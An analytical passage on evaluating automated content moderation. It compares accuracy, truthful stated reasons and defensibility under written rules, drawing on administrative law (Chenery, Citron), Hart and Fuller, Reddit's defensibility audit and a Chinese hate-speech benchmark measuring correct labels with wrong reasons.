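This looks like a legal version of the argument's fourth step. The outcome was permissible and a sound reason for it was available, but the order still could not be upheld on the unsound reason given. Reaching the same result took four more years. The managers had paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million under the plan. Justice Black, dissenting in 1943, thought the Commission's grounds for denying them that profit were already clear enough, and that the majority was sending the case back only to make the Commission "use more words".

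The majority's explanation gives the reasons view only limited support. The majority kept the rule that an appeal court upholds a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, since sending the case back would achieve nothing. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds legislation on grounds that Congress never stated. Agencies are different because Congress has entrusted certain judgements to them alone, so a court that supplied a missing judgement would be taking over the agency's job.

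So *Chenery* protects the allocation of who has the authority to decide at least as much as it protects the person affected. For moderation, it suggests that a wrong reason matters most where the decision calls for judgement. The hate rule clearly covers the vermin remark, so an appeal reviewer could correct the notice and leave the post down. If the post were a bitter joke that might be satire, the reviewer would have to make that judgement properly for the first time.

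Courts also disregard harmless errors, and American law has not settled how this fits with *Chenery*. A post on Notice & Comment, an administrative-law blog, describes two relevant Supreme Court decisions. In 2009 the Court told judges to apply the ordinary harmless-error rule to agencies, without citing *Chenery*. Later, in *Calcutt*, it insisted on sending cases back to the agency in all but exceptional circumstances, without mentioning harmless error.

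The U.S. Supreme Court took up the conflict in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The agency had refused to authorise flavoured e-cigarettes without considering the marketing plans that applicants had submitted. A lower court set the refusals aside, and the justices unanimously held that it had used the wrong standard for harmless error. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) reports that the justices gave the lower court little further guidance. A court may not need to send a case back if the error had no bearing on the agency's procedure or the substance of its decision. But the article adds that proof that the agency would have reached the same result is not always enough.

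If the notice gave the wrong time for the football post, the error would be harmless by almost any standard. Wrongly citing the slur as the reason for removal is harder to excuse, even if the platform would certainly have removed the post anyway, because the mistake concerns the whole basis of the decision.

### When there are no reasons to review

In the 1947 decision, the Court also required an agency to state its grounds clearly enough for a judge to understand them. An automated system may leave the agency with no grounds to state. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes Colorado's public benefits system, into which programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied public health insurance to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Officials took two years to fix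 it. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors.

The system did not record the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so nobody could properly review the decision. Citron argues that poor notices also discouraged people from asking for a hearing, and that those who got one faced officials inclined to believe that computers seldom make mistakes. She further objects that programmers had in effect made new rules without the authority to do so and out of public view.

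Most of Citron's examples are wrong outcomes, which a defender of the outcome view would also condemn. Her point about unauthorised rules applies even when the outcome is right. If a classifier treats every slur as a violation, it enforces a rule that the platform never adopted, even in the football case, where the result happens to be right. A notice that cites the published hate rule would conceal this.

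### Huang's easy and hard cases

Few people want moderators to explain every decision about a spam comment in as much detail as a court would. Huang tries to identify when reasons matter, and begins with four objections to using accuracy as the main measure of moderation.

The first argument is that nobody can get every case right, because people reasonably disagree about which decisions are right. Huang counts 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the 20 years to June 2024. At least one justice dissented in 26 of them, and seven were decided five to four. If trained judges with months to deliberate disagree this often, a platform cannot expect its annotators to produce one correct answer. Huang thinks it shouldn't try, since perfect accuracy would mean imposing a single set of values on users from very different cultures.

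Huang also distinguishes the accuracy of individual decisions from that of the whole system, which includes consistency, predictability and how fairly errors are spread. A system could be 99.99% accurate and still be worrying if the remaining errors fell mostly on gay and transgender users or racial minorities. These two objections improve the outcome view more than they refute it, because a careful defender already wants error rates for each group and would readily add consistency.

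The other two objections cut deeper. Huang argues that accuracy suits easy cases and not hard ones, and that moderation is a form of government, which has to be legitimate as well as correct. A case can be hard for any of four reasons:

- The facts or context are unclear. "William is such a Cheesehead" may be an affectionate remark about a Green Bay Packers fan to an American, and a wartime slur to a Dutch reader.
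- The rule is vague. Meta removed a post with a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels under a ban on "support" or "praise" for dangerous people, and its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, found that the rule gave no examples of either.
- Several rules apply. Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack because of its ban on child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance.
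- The wording of a rule conflicts with its purpose or with a higher principle. Facebook removed a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board agreed that this followed the rule, but overturned it because it went against Facebook's stated values and human-rights law.

Easy cases need accuracy, speed and transparency. Huang uses "transparency" mainly to mean disclosing how the system works and performs, with notices to individual users as far as is practical. Hard cases need justification and participation, which means that the platform should explain how it dealt with the facts, the rule and the context, and that users should be able to comment and appeal. The explanation has to be good enough to count as a justification, even if it doesn't persuade everyone.

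Huang then compares four kinds of moderator. The table leaves out transparency, which depends on the platform's policy more than on who moderates.

| Moderator | Accuracy in easy cases | Speed in easy cases | Justification in hard cases | Participation in hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional classifier | High | Superior | Low | Low |
| Language model | High | High | Medium | High |
| Ordinary human moderator | High | Medium | Medium | High |
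| Expert | Superior | Low | Superior | Medium |

Huang drew these judgements from the literature and did not measure them. Based on them, Huang proposes a workflow in which traditional classifiers sort the content and decide the easier categories, such as copyright infringement. Language models screen the categories that often produce hard cases, such as hate speech, and pass the posts they are least confident about to human moderators. The moderators decide those posts and any appeals, and may ask a language model for background. After they decide, the model drafts the explanation. Users can contest the result in conversation with the model, and experts handle the most important cases and those where users remain dissatisfied.

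Huang concedes much to the outcome view by accepting Meta's account that most cases are easy and saying that the result matters most in those cases. For most of what platforms remove, the two views would therefore lead to nearly the same judgment of a system. But Huang does not concede that a false notice is acceptable in an easy case, since a notice that misinforms the user can hardly count as transparent.

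The division also depends on sorting the cases correctly. A careful reader can easily judge the football post, but the classifier in the earlier example gave it a high score because of the slur. A workflow that uses confidence to identify hard cases could treat such a post as easy, and nobody would examine the reason. Huang acknowledges that language models tend to be overconfident and that their uncertainty matches human disagreement poorly. Sending a random sample of the "easy" cases to human moderators would help, though Huang's workflow does not include this step.

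A bigger difficulty is that the language model writes its explanation after a person has decided. Huang cites evidence that models can explain a decision well once they know the outcome, even when they might not have understood the post unaided. But such a model can also write a fluent defence of a decision that the moderator made for a different reason or by mistake. Huang warns that convincing but misleading explanations do not validly justify a decision, and suggests that regulators could give users a right to contest them or require more openness about the models. A simpler precaution would be for the moderator to record the offending words and the rule before the model drafts anything, then check the draft against that record.

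### Whether the stated reason must be the real one

Judges and officials also rationalise their decisions. A judge may decide on instinct and find the legal grounds afterwards, and the written opinion will look much the same as if the grounds had come first. If the reasons view requires decision-makers to report honestly how they reached their decisions, hardly any institution can meet that requirement.

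The rule in *Chenery* doesn't depend on what the decision-makers privately thought. The Supreme Court judged the Securities and Exchange Commission's order by the ground given in its published opinion, and when that ground failed, the order could not stand. A platform could follow the same rule, so that if a user shows the stated reason for a removal is false, the platform has to review the post again instead of replying that the removal was correct anyway.

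A drawback of this standard is that it allows some unfaithful reasons. A notice that quotes the vermin remark would withstand any challenge, even though the slur produced the label. The notice is still flawed because of Schauer's point about commitment. By giving that reason, the platform implies that it will treat similar remarks alike and leave up posts that quote slurs to condemn them, but a classifier that reacts to slurs will do neither. A human official who rationalises a decision can at least read the opinion and try to follow it next time, whereas sending a template notice doesn't change the classifier.

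Another objection is that the origin of a justification doesn't affect whether it is good. A proof is valid if every line is correct, however the mathematician came up with it. By the same reasoning, the vermin remark justifies removing the football post whether the classifier noticed it, an employee found it later or nobody ever mentioned it.

This is right about whether good grounds exist, and it shows that the fourth step is too strong if it means that a false reason permanently invalidates a decision. The Commission was allowed to give better reasons later, and according to the 1947 judgment, its first mistake gave the managers no right to keep the benefit. Likewise, the supporter should get a fresh decision and a corrected notice, but not necessarily the post back. Until then, the platform has only a justification that it could give, and the supporter cannot answer it. If the case calls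 for judgement, perhaps nobody has made that judgement.

### The cost of explaining every removal

Under the argument from power, a platform owes reasons mainly when it acts against someone. Explaining only those decisions would cost much less than explaining every decision, because most decisions leave a post up. In the invented example of 100,000 posts, the system removed 1,200. At that rate, a platform with a billion posts a day would have to explain 12 million removals. If each explanation cost one cent, the total would be $120,000 a day, compared with $10 million to run a language model on every post at the same price.

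Checking that the explanations are true is much more expensive. Huang reports that ordinary human moderators spend about 10 to 30 seconds on an item. At that pace, checking 12 million explanations a day would take between about 4,200 and 12,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Some of the largest platforms could perhaps afford this, but smaller ones with the same rate of removals per moderator could not. Ten seconds is also not long to check an argument.

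Vredenburgh's version of the duty is easier to meet because it requires an explanation of the general rules, not an individual account of each decision. She would also give people free expert help, from staff or in some cases from AI systems, and would require more where the stakes are higher. American law already varies the duty in this way. Lenders must give the principal reasons whenever they turn down an applicant, while employers generally have to justify a hiring practice only once there is evidence of discrimination.

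Citron identifies a mistake in the usual way of counting these costs. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing, among other things, the cost of an extra safeguard against its likely value. Hiring an expert to find out why a computer system cut one person's benefits will nearly always look too expensive for that case alone. But the expert has to be paid only once, and if the expert finds a faulty rule, everyone subject to that rule could benefit. Similarly, a platform might reasonably decline to investigate why its classifier removed one football post and still have good reason to investigate why it removes posts that quote slurs.

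## The view that a decision must follow from the written rules

Suppose the football supporter had not mentioned vermin and had written: "All those refugees in the away end, though. Absolute zoo in there." The hate rule forbids comparing people to animals because of their refugee status. "Zoo" might be such a comparison, or it might only mean that the stand was noisy. One moderator could remove the post and another leave it up without either misreading the rule.

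On the outcome view, one of these moderators is wrong, and which one depends on who set the reference label. The reasons view helps little, because both moderators could give a true and relevant reason. O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, hold that both decisions can be correct because the written rules can support either. If so, a system deserves trust if its decisions stay within what the rules allow, even when a particular moderator decided differently on the same posts.

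### When several decisions can be correct

Volunteers moderate most of Reddit. They run communities called subreddits, each with its own rules on top of the platform's. Moderators often contradict one another. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million entries from five years of moderation logs in 24 subreddits and found that about one case in seven was disputed. They counted a case as disputed when more than one moderator had acted on it and their actions differed. Some of these disputes may not come from unclear rules, since one moderator may have been correcting another's mistake.

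O'Herlihy and Català call the resulting problem the "Agreement Trap". Moderators settle unclear cases using context and local habit as well as the text of the rules. A system trained on their labels learns those habits and may score better than one that keeps to the text. A low F1 score could mean that the system made mistakes, that the moderators disagreed or that the rule was ambiguous. A platform might respond by retraining the system, briefing its moderators or rewriting the rule, but it cannot tell from the score which to do.

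Reddit's researchers don't regard ambiguity as a defect in itself. Rules worded as broad principles can cover situations that nobody foresaw, while very specific rules can create loopholes. The researchers would rather measure ambiguity and avoid automated enforcement where they find it, whereas *CoPE*'s developers tried to remove it from their policies.

### Three levels of defensibility

A decision counts as defensible if someone can derive it from the post, the platform's and the community's rules, and the community's precedents, without adding any other premise. O'Herlihy and Català distinguish three levels:

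- Level 1, robustly defensible: an explicit rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision.
- Level 2, plausibly defensible: the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision.
- Level 3, indefensible: no explicit rule authorises the decision, or the post complies with the rule cited against it, or the reasoning depends on ideas that are not in the rules.

They then compute two figures for any set of decisions:

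Defensibility Index = decisions at level 1 or 2 ÷ all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions for which the rules could also support the opposite ÷ all decisions

They want a Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%.

A language model does the grading. This auditor receives the post, the rules, the precedents and a proposed decision, and it has to fill in five fields in a fixed order. For the zoo post and the proposed decision "remove", an audit might run like this:

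1. Chain of logic: the post likens a stand containing refugees to a zoo, zoos hold animals, and the rule forbids comparing refugees to animals, so removal follows.
2. Rule cited: the hate rule's ban on animal comparisons.
3. Weight of precedent (high, medium or low): medium, because moderators have removed some posts like this and left others up.
4. Inverse check (yes or no): yes, the rules could also support leaving the post up, because people often call a noisy crowd a zoo.
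5. Level of defensibility: 2.

If the proposed decision had been to leave the post up, the audit would probably also have ended at level 2. For the original post about vermin, a decision to remove it should reach level 1, with a "no" at the inverse check, and a decision to leave it up should fall to level 3.

The auditor is deliberately made to name a rule before it grades the decision. A language model writes each word based on the words before it, so the auditor has to grade the decision in light of that rule. But the auditor has already seen the proposed decision and may choose a rule that fits it. Na's guardrails seemed to reach a verdict before writing their reasoning, and O'Herlihy and Català themselves cite evidence that written reasoning can be rationalisation after the fact. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for posts that combine images and text, leaves less room for this because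 its creators break each policy into small rules beforehand and record, for instance, which rules override others.

### A score for the auditor's stability

O'Herlihy and Català also wanted a warning for cases where the audit itself is shaky. The auditor's confidence in its final answer was no use, since it stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even when the classification reversed. They built a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers at particular points in the audit. One of the three components turned out to have almost no effect, which leaves approximately

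S ≈ exp(0.63 × log *p* − 0.36 × *q*)

where *p* is the probability of the level that the auditor finds likeliest, and *q* is the probability that it answers "yes" at the inverse check. If *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.05, the score is about 0.98. If *p* is 0.60 and *q* is 0.90, it is about 0.52.

They interpret the score as the probability that a decision is not indefensible, but they fitted it to the auditor's verdicts, so it predicts the auditor's verdict rather than whether that verdict is right. The score also rises with the auditor's confidence in any level, including the lowest, so an auditor that is nearly certain a decision is indefensible still produces a score of about 0.7. On the random sample, decisions that the auditor rated indefensible averaged about 0.71, compared with 0.90 or slightly more for the others.

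O'Herlihy and Català measured the auditor's consistency more directly by having it grade 100 contested cases 1,000 times each. Even with the model's randomness set very low, half of the cases received their most common level in fewer than 80% of the runs. In 44 cases, the auditor rated the decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of the runs. Half of the cases were chosen because they had flipped in an earlier test, so ordinary decisions should be steadier.

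O'Herlihy and Català attribute this instability mainly to ambiguous rules. When they increased the randomness, the unsteady cases remained about one and a half times as variable as the steady ones, whereas pure noise should have made the two groups equally variable. This is good evidence that something about the cases causes the variation, but it needn't be the rules. Posts in slang that the auditor interprets poorly could produce the same pattern even under a perfectly clear rule.

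They also report that the actions were "perfectly stable", with 84,000 approvals, 16,000 removals and no changes, while the reasoning varied. But the proposed action is one of the inputs to the audit. If 84 cases came with "approve" and 16 with "remove", running each case 1,000 times would give exactly those totals, however the auditor behaved.

### The results at Reddit

The study covers more than 193,000 decisions from four datasets. The comparison with human labels uses two of them, a random sample from 398 communities and a second sample with extra contested cases. O'Herlihy and Català chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the auditor, partly for its low cost.

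| | Random sample | Sample with extra contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions audited | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 against moderators' labels | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Apparent misses that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Accurate but indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

More than nine in ten of the system's decisions on the random sample were acceptable according to the Defensibility Index, although its F1 score makes it look too poor to use. The auditor judged about 80% of the system's apparent misses, in which it left up a post that a moderator removed, to be consistent with the rules.

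In the contested sample, the system and the moderators disagreed 6,760 times, and the auditor rated the system's decision indefensible in 1,311 of those cases. In the other 5,449, either the moderators had applied an unwritten norm or the rules allowed both decisions. The study gives no separate figures for these two explanations, but the difference matters because an unwritten norm may be something that users know and want enforced.

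Some of the gap between the two measures arises because F1 ignores posts that a system correctly leaves up, while the Defensibility Index counts them. Based on the number of disagreements, the system's plain accuracy on the contested sample was 66%, which is 21 points below the Defensibility Index, while F1 was 33 points below. The paper doesn't give enough figures to calculate plain accuracy exactly for the random sample. If disagreements there were defensible as often as in the contested sample, it was around 90%, close to the Defensibility Index of 92.3%.

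The "accurate but indefensible" decisions matter more for the question of wrong explanations because they are hidden errors, in which the label matches the moderator's but the auditor finds no way to derive it from the rules. The 5.8% in the contested sample appears to be a share of all decisions, since the paper's totals roughly add up only on that reading. It would be about 9% of the labels that matched. In the random sample, the auditor rejected 7.7% of all decisions, and about 6% of all decisions were rejected even though they matched the moderator's. Moderators had therefore made the same decision in roughly three-quarters of the rejected cases.

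O'Herlihy and Català interpret these cases as failures shared by the system and the moderators. That may be right, particularly if the system learned from labels like these. But when the system under test and a moderator who knows the community reach the same decision, and a low-cost language model disagrees, the language model may be wrong.

### Why most decisions pass

The Defensibility Index sets a low bar in two ways. Level 2 counts as a pass, so the system gets full credit for any decision the rules could reasonably support. A decision to leave a post up also passes easily because most rules are prohibitions. Unlike a removal, which needs a rule that authorises it, an approval needs only the absence of a clear violation.

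In the invented example of 100,000 posts, a system that removed nothing would be 99.6% accurate. Its Defensibility Index would be at least as high, assuming that leaving up a post within the rules is always defensible. The index therefore shares accuracy's weakness when violations are rare. Every apparent miss is also an approval, so the figure of about 80% covers only the type of decision that passes most easily. The figure would be more informative if the auditor had also graded the moderators' removals of the same posts. If those removals were mostly at level 1 and the system's approvals mostly at level 2, both would pass, but the moderators would have followed the rules more closely.

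The Defensibility Index also doesn't measure consistency, because either decision in an ambiguous case counts as defensible. A system could decide whether to remove each zoo post by tossing a coin and still get a perfect score, even though two supporters who wrote the same words could be treated differently.

A different problem with the Ambiguity Index is that it can count plain mistakes as ambiguity. In repeated audits of the random sample, the auditor answered "yes" at the inverse check for 86% to 90% of the decisions it rated indefensible. If removing a harmless post is indefensible, for example, the rules do support the opposite decision, but the removal is a mistake and need not involve any ambiguity. Indefensible decisions with a "yes" made up roughly 30% of the index in those audits. The index was also between 22% and 23% in those audits, against 18.3% in the main results for the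 same sample, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Whether the auditor can be trusted

All of these measures depend on a language model's judgement, so they may reflect that model's preferences rather than what the rules allow. O'Herlihy and Català acknowledge this charge of circularity and give four replies.

Their first reply is that the Defensibility Index would be low if the auditor simply preferred the system's decisions, whereas it is high. This seems backwards, because an auditor that favoured the system would approve more of its decisions and so raise the index. The worry about favouritism is plausible, because an appendix describes a calibration on the contested sample's cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite both made the decisions and audited them. The paper warns that using one model for both roles inflates the stability score.

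The second reply is a human check, in which 121 people rated 30 decisions and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's levels. The average rating for each decision is reliable with so many raters, but because there were only 30 decisions, the true correlation could easily be anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.8, by a standard approximation. The correlation also shows only that people and the auditor ranked the decisions similarly. It could be just as high if people were stricter throughout and rejected many decisions that the auditor passed.

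A better reply comes from r/AskReddit, one of Reddit's largest communities. Its moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. The rules exist in three versions: headings, headings with short descriptions and examples, and a full text with exceptions and worked examples. O'Herlihy and Català had one auditor grade the same 37,286 decisions against each version.

| Rule text given to the auditor | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
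|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| With short descriptions and examples | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full text | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

Most of the change came from removals. With headings alone, the auditor judged 32.0% of removals ambiguous and 48.5% robustly defensible. With either fuller version of the rules, the ambiguous share fell to 10.2% and the robustly defensible share rose to 74.6%. This shows that the auditor did not ignore the rules. Short descriptions under the headings achieved nearly all of the reduction in ambiguity, which is useful for moderators to know.

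The experiment doesn't show whether the auditor understood the extra text. A longer rule might make a language model answer "no" more often at the inverse check even if the added sentences don't help decide whether the post is allowed. One could test this by adding irrelevant text of the same length, or by reversing an exception and checking whether the verdicts reverse, much as *CoPE* varied its policies. Also, few communities have rules as thorough as r/AskReddit's.

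The last reply is that cases the auditor marks as ambiguous also have less stable scores, so the two measures support each other. But both come from the same model, and the score includes the probability of a "yes" at the inverse check, which the Ambiguity Index also counts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right. O'Herlihy and Català also acknowledge that a decision citing a real rule can pass the audit even though the rule does not apply in that way.

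### Automating only where the rules are clear

O'Herlihy and Català propose a "Governance Gate" that would let a system enforce rules automatically only in communities that meet both targets over at least 25 audited decisions. Human moderators would handle the rest. Of 270 communities with enough decisions, 165 did well on both measures. Another 65 had a high average Defensibility Index of 92.2% but an Ambiguity Index of 23.0%. Those communities would need clearer rules or human judgement, and retraining the system would not help. In the other 40, the Defensibility Index averaged only 67.7%.

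That diagnosis is an advantage over a single accuracy score, which would not separate the last two groups. But no one has seen the gate work in practice. O'Herlihy and Català audited past decisions, used none of them for live enforcement, and had not deployed the framework when they wrote.

They calculate that the gate would keep 78.6% of decisions automated and cut the indefensible rate from 5.66% to 2.72%. They describe this as a 64.9% reduction in risk, but the rate falls by only 52%. Their figures for all the scenarios in the paper can be reproduced by multiplying the indefensible rate among automated decisions by the share of communities still automated, then comparing the result with a starting rate of about 6.1%. This calculation counts every decision handed to a human as risk removed, so a gate that automated nothing would reduce risk by 100%. Yet the moderators had agreed with many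 of the decisions that the auditor rejected.

Even the 52% is probably optimistic. O'Herlihy and Català chose the thresholds using the same communities for which they report the improvement, and communities selected for having few indefensible decisions will naturally show a low rate of them. A fair test would select communities on one month's decisions and measure the rate on the next month's. Luck also matters in samples as small as 25. A community where only 80% of decisions were really defensible would still have about a one in ten chance of reaching the 90% target. The data came from 4,565 communities, most of which had fewer than 25 decisions to audit.

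### Hart's core and penumbra

O'Herlihy and Català take the idea of an ambiguous area around a rule from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly forbids cars, but it is debatable whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the settled cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. The vermin remark is in the core of the hate rule, and the zoo remark is in its penumbra.

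Hart also argued that nobody can decide penumbral cases by deduction, because logic does not determine whether a toy car is a vehicle. "Fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded," Hart wrote, and someone has to take responsibility for the classification. This is a problem for O'Herlihy and Català, because deriving the removal of the zoo post requires the premise that calling a stand full of refugees a zoo compares them to animals. The rule does not contain that premise, and the precedents conflict on it. Strictly, then, many level 2 decisions fail the requirement that a derivation add nothing to the rules.

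They could repair the definition by counting a decision as defensible if it follows from at least one reasonable reading of the rule. That is sensible, but somebody must judge which readings are reasonable, and people may agree on that no more than they agree on labels. Two members of Majumdar's team compared the decisions of pairs of models that had disagreed about a post. Their agreement on which model had decided better was only fair (kappa 0.27), and their agreement on which had better support in the policy was similar (0.25).

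Unwritten norms cause a related difficulty, because a community's settled practice can determine what a written rule means there. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes how umpires in baseball's two major leagues used to call strikes differently under the same rulebook. Nobody concluded that an American League umpire could use the National League's strike zone. Moderators who remove a post under such a practice may likewise be applying the rule correctly, even though a reader who had only the text would object. Giving the auditor precedents helps if they record the practice.

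In cases at the core of a rule, the three views mostly favour the same result. The hate rule requires removing the vermin remark, a competent annotator would label it a violation, and a true and relevant reason is easy to give. The rules view still resembles the outcome view in that the audit does not check why the system made its decision. If a classifier removes the football post because of the slur, and the notice falsely accuses the supporter of using it, the removal should still pass at level 1. A coin toss that came out as "remove" would pass too. In *Chenery*, the court refused to uphold an order on grounds that the agency could have given but did not, whereas the Reddit audit accepts a decision on such grounds.

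Like the reasons view, this view holds that a matching label is not enough. A removal that no rule authorises fails the audit, even if every moderator in the community would have made it. A platform could bring the two views closer by giving the auditor the notice as well as the decision, and having it check whether the reason in the notice supports the removal. This check could expose false facts and wrong rules, but not unfaithful reasons.

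The rules view and the reasons view differ on cases in the penumbra, where the written rules don't settle the decision. High accuracy on these cases shows that a system makes the same choices as its annotators. The reasons view also requires someone to make the choice and explain it to the user. The rules view accepts either choice and gives no guidance on making it, so O'Herlihy and Català want human moderators to keep moderating the communities where such cases are common.

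### Following a bad rule

A decision can follow from a rule and still be bad. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, gave the example of a railway station with a rule against sleeping, which the owners meant for people who might otherwise live there. The rule also covers a passenger who nods off while waiting for a delayed train, and applying it to him would be absurd. Schauer prefers this to Fuller's better-known example, a military truck mounted in the park as a war memorial, because the passenger is certainly asleep, while people can argue about whether such a truck is still a vehicle.

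Facebook's removal of the napalm photograph had the same structure. If the auditor had been given only the ban on child nudity, it should have rated the removal robustly defensible and Facebook's later decision to restore the picture indefensible. The Ambiguity Index would not have flagged the case, because the rule was clear. A community could pass the Governance Gate more easily with a clear but unjust rule than with a humane but vague one.

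Hart answered by separating the question of whether a rule is valid from the question of whether anyone should obey it, since a valid rule may be wicked: "Law is not morality; do not let it supplant morality." Applied to moderation, this distinction makes the audit more useful. If a bad removal follows from the rule, the platform should change the rule rather than blame the system or the moderator. A system free to ignore the text whenever the result seemed wrong would be making its own rules, as the programmers in Citron's account of Colorado did. But users who ask whether they can rely on a platform's enforcement also care whether its rules are good, and a high Defensibility Index is no evidence that they are.

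Reddit has begun testing a separate product, Rules Hub, that is closer to Fuller's approach. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rule, and that moderators choose whether the tool flags suspected violations or removes them. Over 700 communities had tried it by August 2026. A system that considers intent could spare Fuller's sleeping passenger. It could also remove a post that complies with every word of the rules, and the author would then have to dispute an intention the moderators may never have written down.

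## How often correct labels rest on wrong reasons

How much the disagreement between the three views matters in practice depends on how often a correct label comes with a wrong reason.

### What follows from accuracy alone

Accuracy doesn't depend on reasons, so two systems with identical labels get the same score, including a perfect one, even if one system always gives sound reasons and the other never does.

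Someone who also knows how many of the reasons are sound can say more. If a share *a* of the labels is right and a share *s* of the reasons is sound, then the share of decisions with both a right label and a sound reason lies between

max(0, *a* + *s* − 1) and min(*a*, *s*).

The upper limit holds because the overlap of two groups can't be larger than either group. For the lower limit, 100 decisions with *a* = 0.97 and *s* = 0.60 include 40 unsound reasons but only 3 wrong labels, so at least 37 unsound reasons must accompany correct labels. The label is correct and the reason sound in 57 to 60 of the decisions, and the other 37 to 40 correct labels (38% to 41% of all correct labels) rest on unsound reasons.

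That range is narrow only because the labels are so accurate. If *a* and *s* were both 0.60, the share of correct labels with unsound reasons could be anything from zero to two-thirds. In a very accurate system, nearly every bad reason comes with a correct label because there are few wrong labels. Improving the labels further does not reduce the number of bad reasons, and someone still has to measure *s*.

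### Checking the whole record

Yuan and colleagues designed their benchmark of Chinese social-media comments for this purpose. A model writes an explanation in which it tags six answers in a fixed order. A program then extracts the answers and compares them with a reference record, so no other language model has to judge the result. For the football post, the record might look like this:

| Field | Possible answers | Football post |
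|---|---|---|
| Target | Free text | Refugees |
| Type of target | Single, group, none clear | Group |
| Explicitness | Named, implied, none clear | Named |
| Author's stance | Attacks or endorses, opposes, quotes or reports, mentions neutrally | Attacks or endorses |
| Label | Harmful, non-harmful | Harmful |
| Category | General abuse, region/ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and gender identity, status/occupation, body/health, non-attack | Region/ethnicity, or perhaps status/occupation |

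A language model drafted the reference records, and four graduate students then corrected all 8,000 of them. Of the comments, 55% are harmful. Another 1,440 are harmless but misleading, for example because they quote an insult in order to reject it. The researchers kept 1,600 comments for testing and calculated two figures for each model:

Joint match = outputs with all six fields right ÷ all outputs

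Hidden-error rate = outputs with the right label but another field wrong ÷ outputs with the right label

A target counts as right if its wording overlaps enough with the reference (a character-level F1 of at least 0.5). The first figure counts outputs that the program cannot read as failures, and the second excludes them. The table shows results, in percentages, for three large models that received only instructions and three small ones that the researchers had trained on 5,600 of the records.

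| Model | Label score | Joint match | Hidden-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6 | 55.4 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96.9 | 49.6 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95.6 | 46.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 96.7 | 59.5 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 95.3 | 56.0 | 41.1 |
| InternLM3-8B, trained | 96.1 | 59.5 | 38.1 |

The label score is a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless comments. Plain accuracy is nearly the same, since the other two figures imply that GPT-5.5 labelled 97.5% of the comments correctly. But 43.2% of those correct labels came with at least one mistake elsewhere in the record.

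GPT-5.5 had the best label score, but all three small trained models had lower hidden-error rates. A platform that chose among these six models by label score would therefore not get the lowest hidden-error rate. Some of the small models' advantage may come from learning the annotators' conventions, such as how to phrase a target, rather than from understanding the comments better.

The researchers also gave the small models definitions of the categories without training them, which raised their category scores by 7 to 13 points. But among outputs with the right category, the share with a mistake elsewhere hardly changed for Qwen (54.9% before, 54.8% after) and rose for Llama from 48.0% to 51.7%. It fell only for InternLM, from 86.3% to 79.8%.

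### How many of these mistakes are wrong reasons

The 43.2% figure overestimates how often the reasons are wrong, because it counts a mistake in any one field and some fields hardly matter. A model would make a serious error if it recorded that the football post attacks the goalkeeper. But if it recorded that the target is implied, because the insult refers only to "the lot of them", the mistake would not harm the supporter, and a careful annotator might agree with it.

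Annotators disagreed on such points. Three reviewers independently redid 200 records without seeing the reference answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.94 for the label and 0.91 for the author's stance, but 0.80 for the type of target and only 0.67 for explicitness. A fairer benchmark for GPT-5.5's joint match of 55.4% would therefore be how often one careful annotator's complete record matches the reference, rather than 100%.

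The disputed fields also account for most of the models' failures. Yuan and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide responsibility among overlapping causes, to explain the gap between readable outputs and complete matches. They attributed 76.6% to 80.6% of that gap to the three fields about the target. They don't regard every mismatch as a misunderstanding, and they recommend accepting equivalent descriptions of a target.

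The category is a better guide to wrong reasons, because the reviewers agreed on it almost perfectly (0.935) and choosing the wrong category is close to citing the wrong rule. The published rates imply that GPT-5.5 had the right label for 97.5% of comments but the right category for 89.5%, so it had the right label and the wrong category for at least 8%.

Those cases are nearly all harmful comments, because every harmless comment belongs in "non-attack" and a model that correctly calls a comment harmless can hardly choose another category. Harmful comments make up 55% of the test. So of the comments GPT-5.5 correctly called harmful, it put about 15% in the wrong category. By the same calculation, the figure for the other five models is between 10% and 13%.

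These percentages are only a rough measure of wrong reasons. A comment can insult both someone's region and occupation, but the benchmark counts only the main category as correct, so some of the "wrong" categories would be acceptable grounds for removal. The percentages also miss some wrong reasons because they leave out records with the right category but the wrong target.

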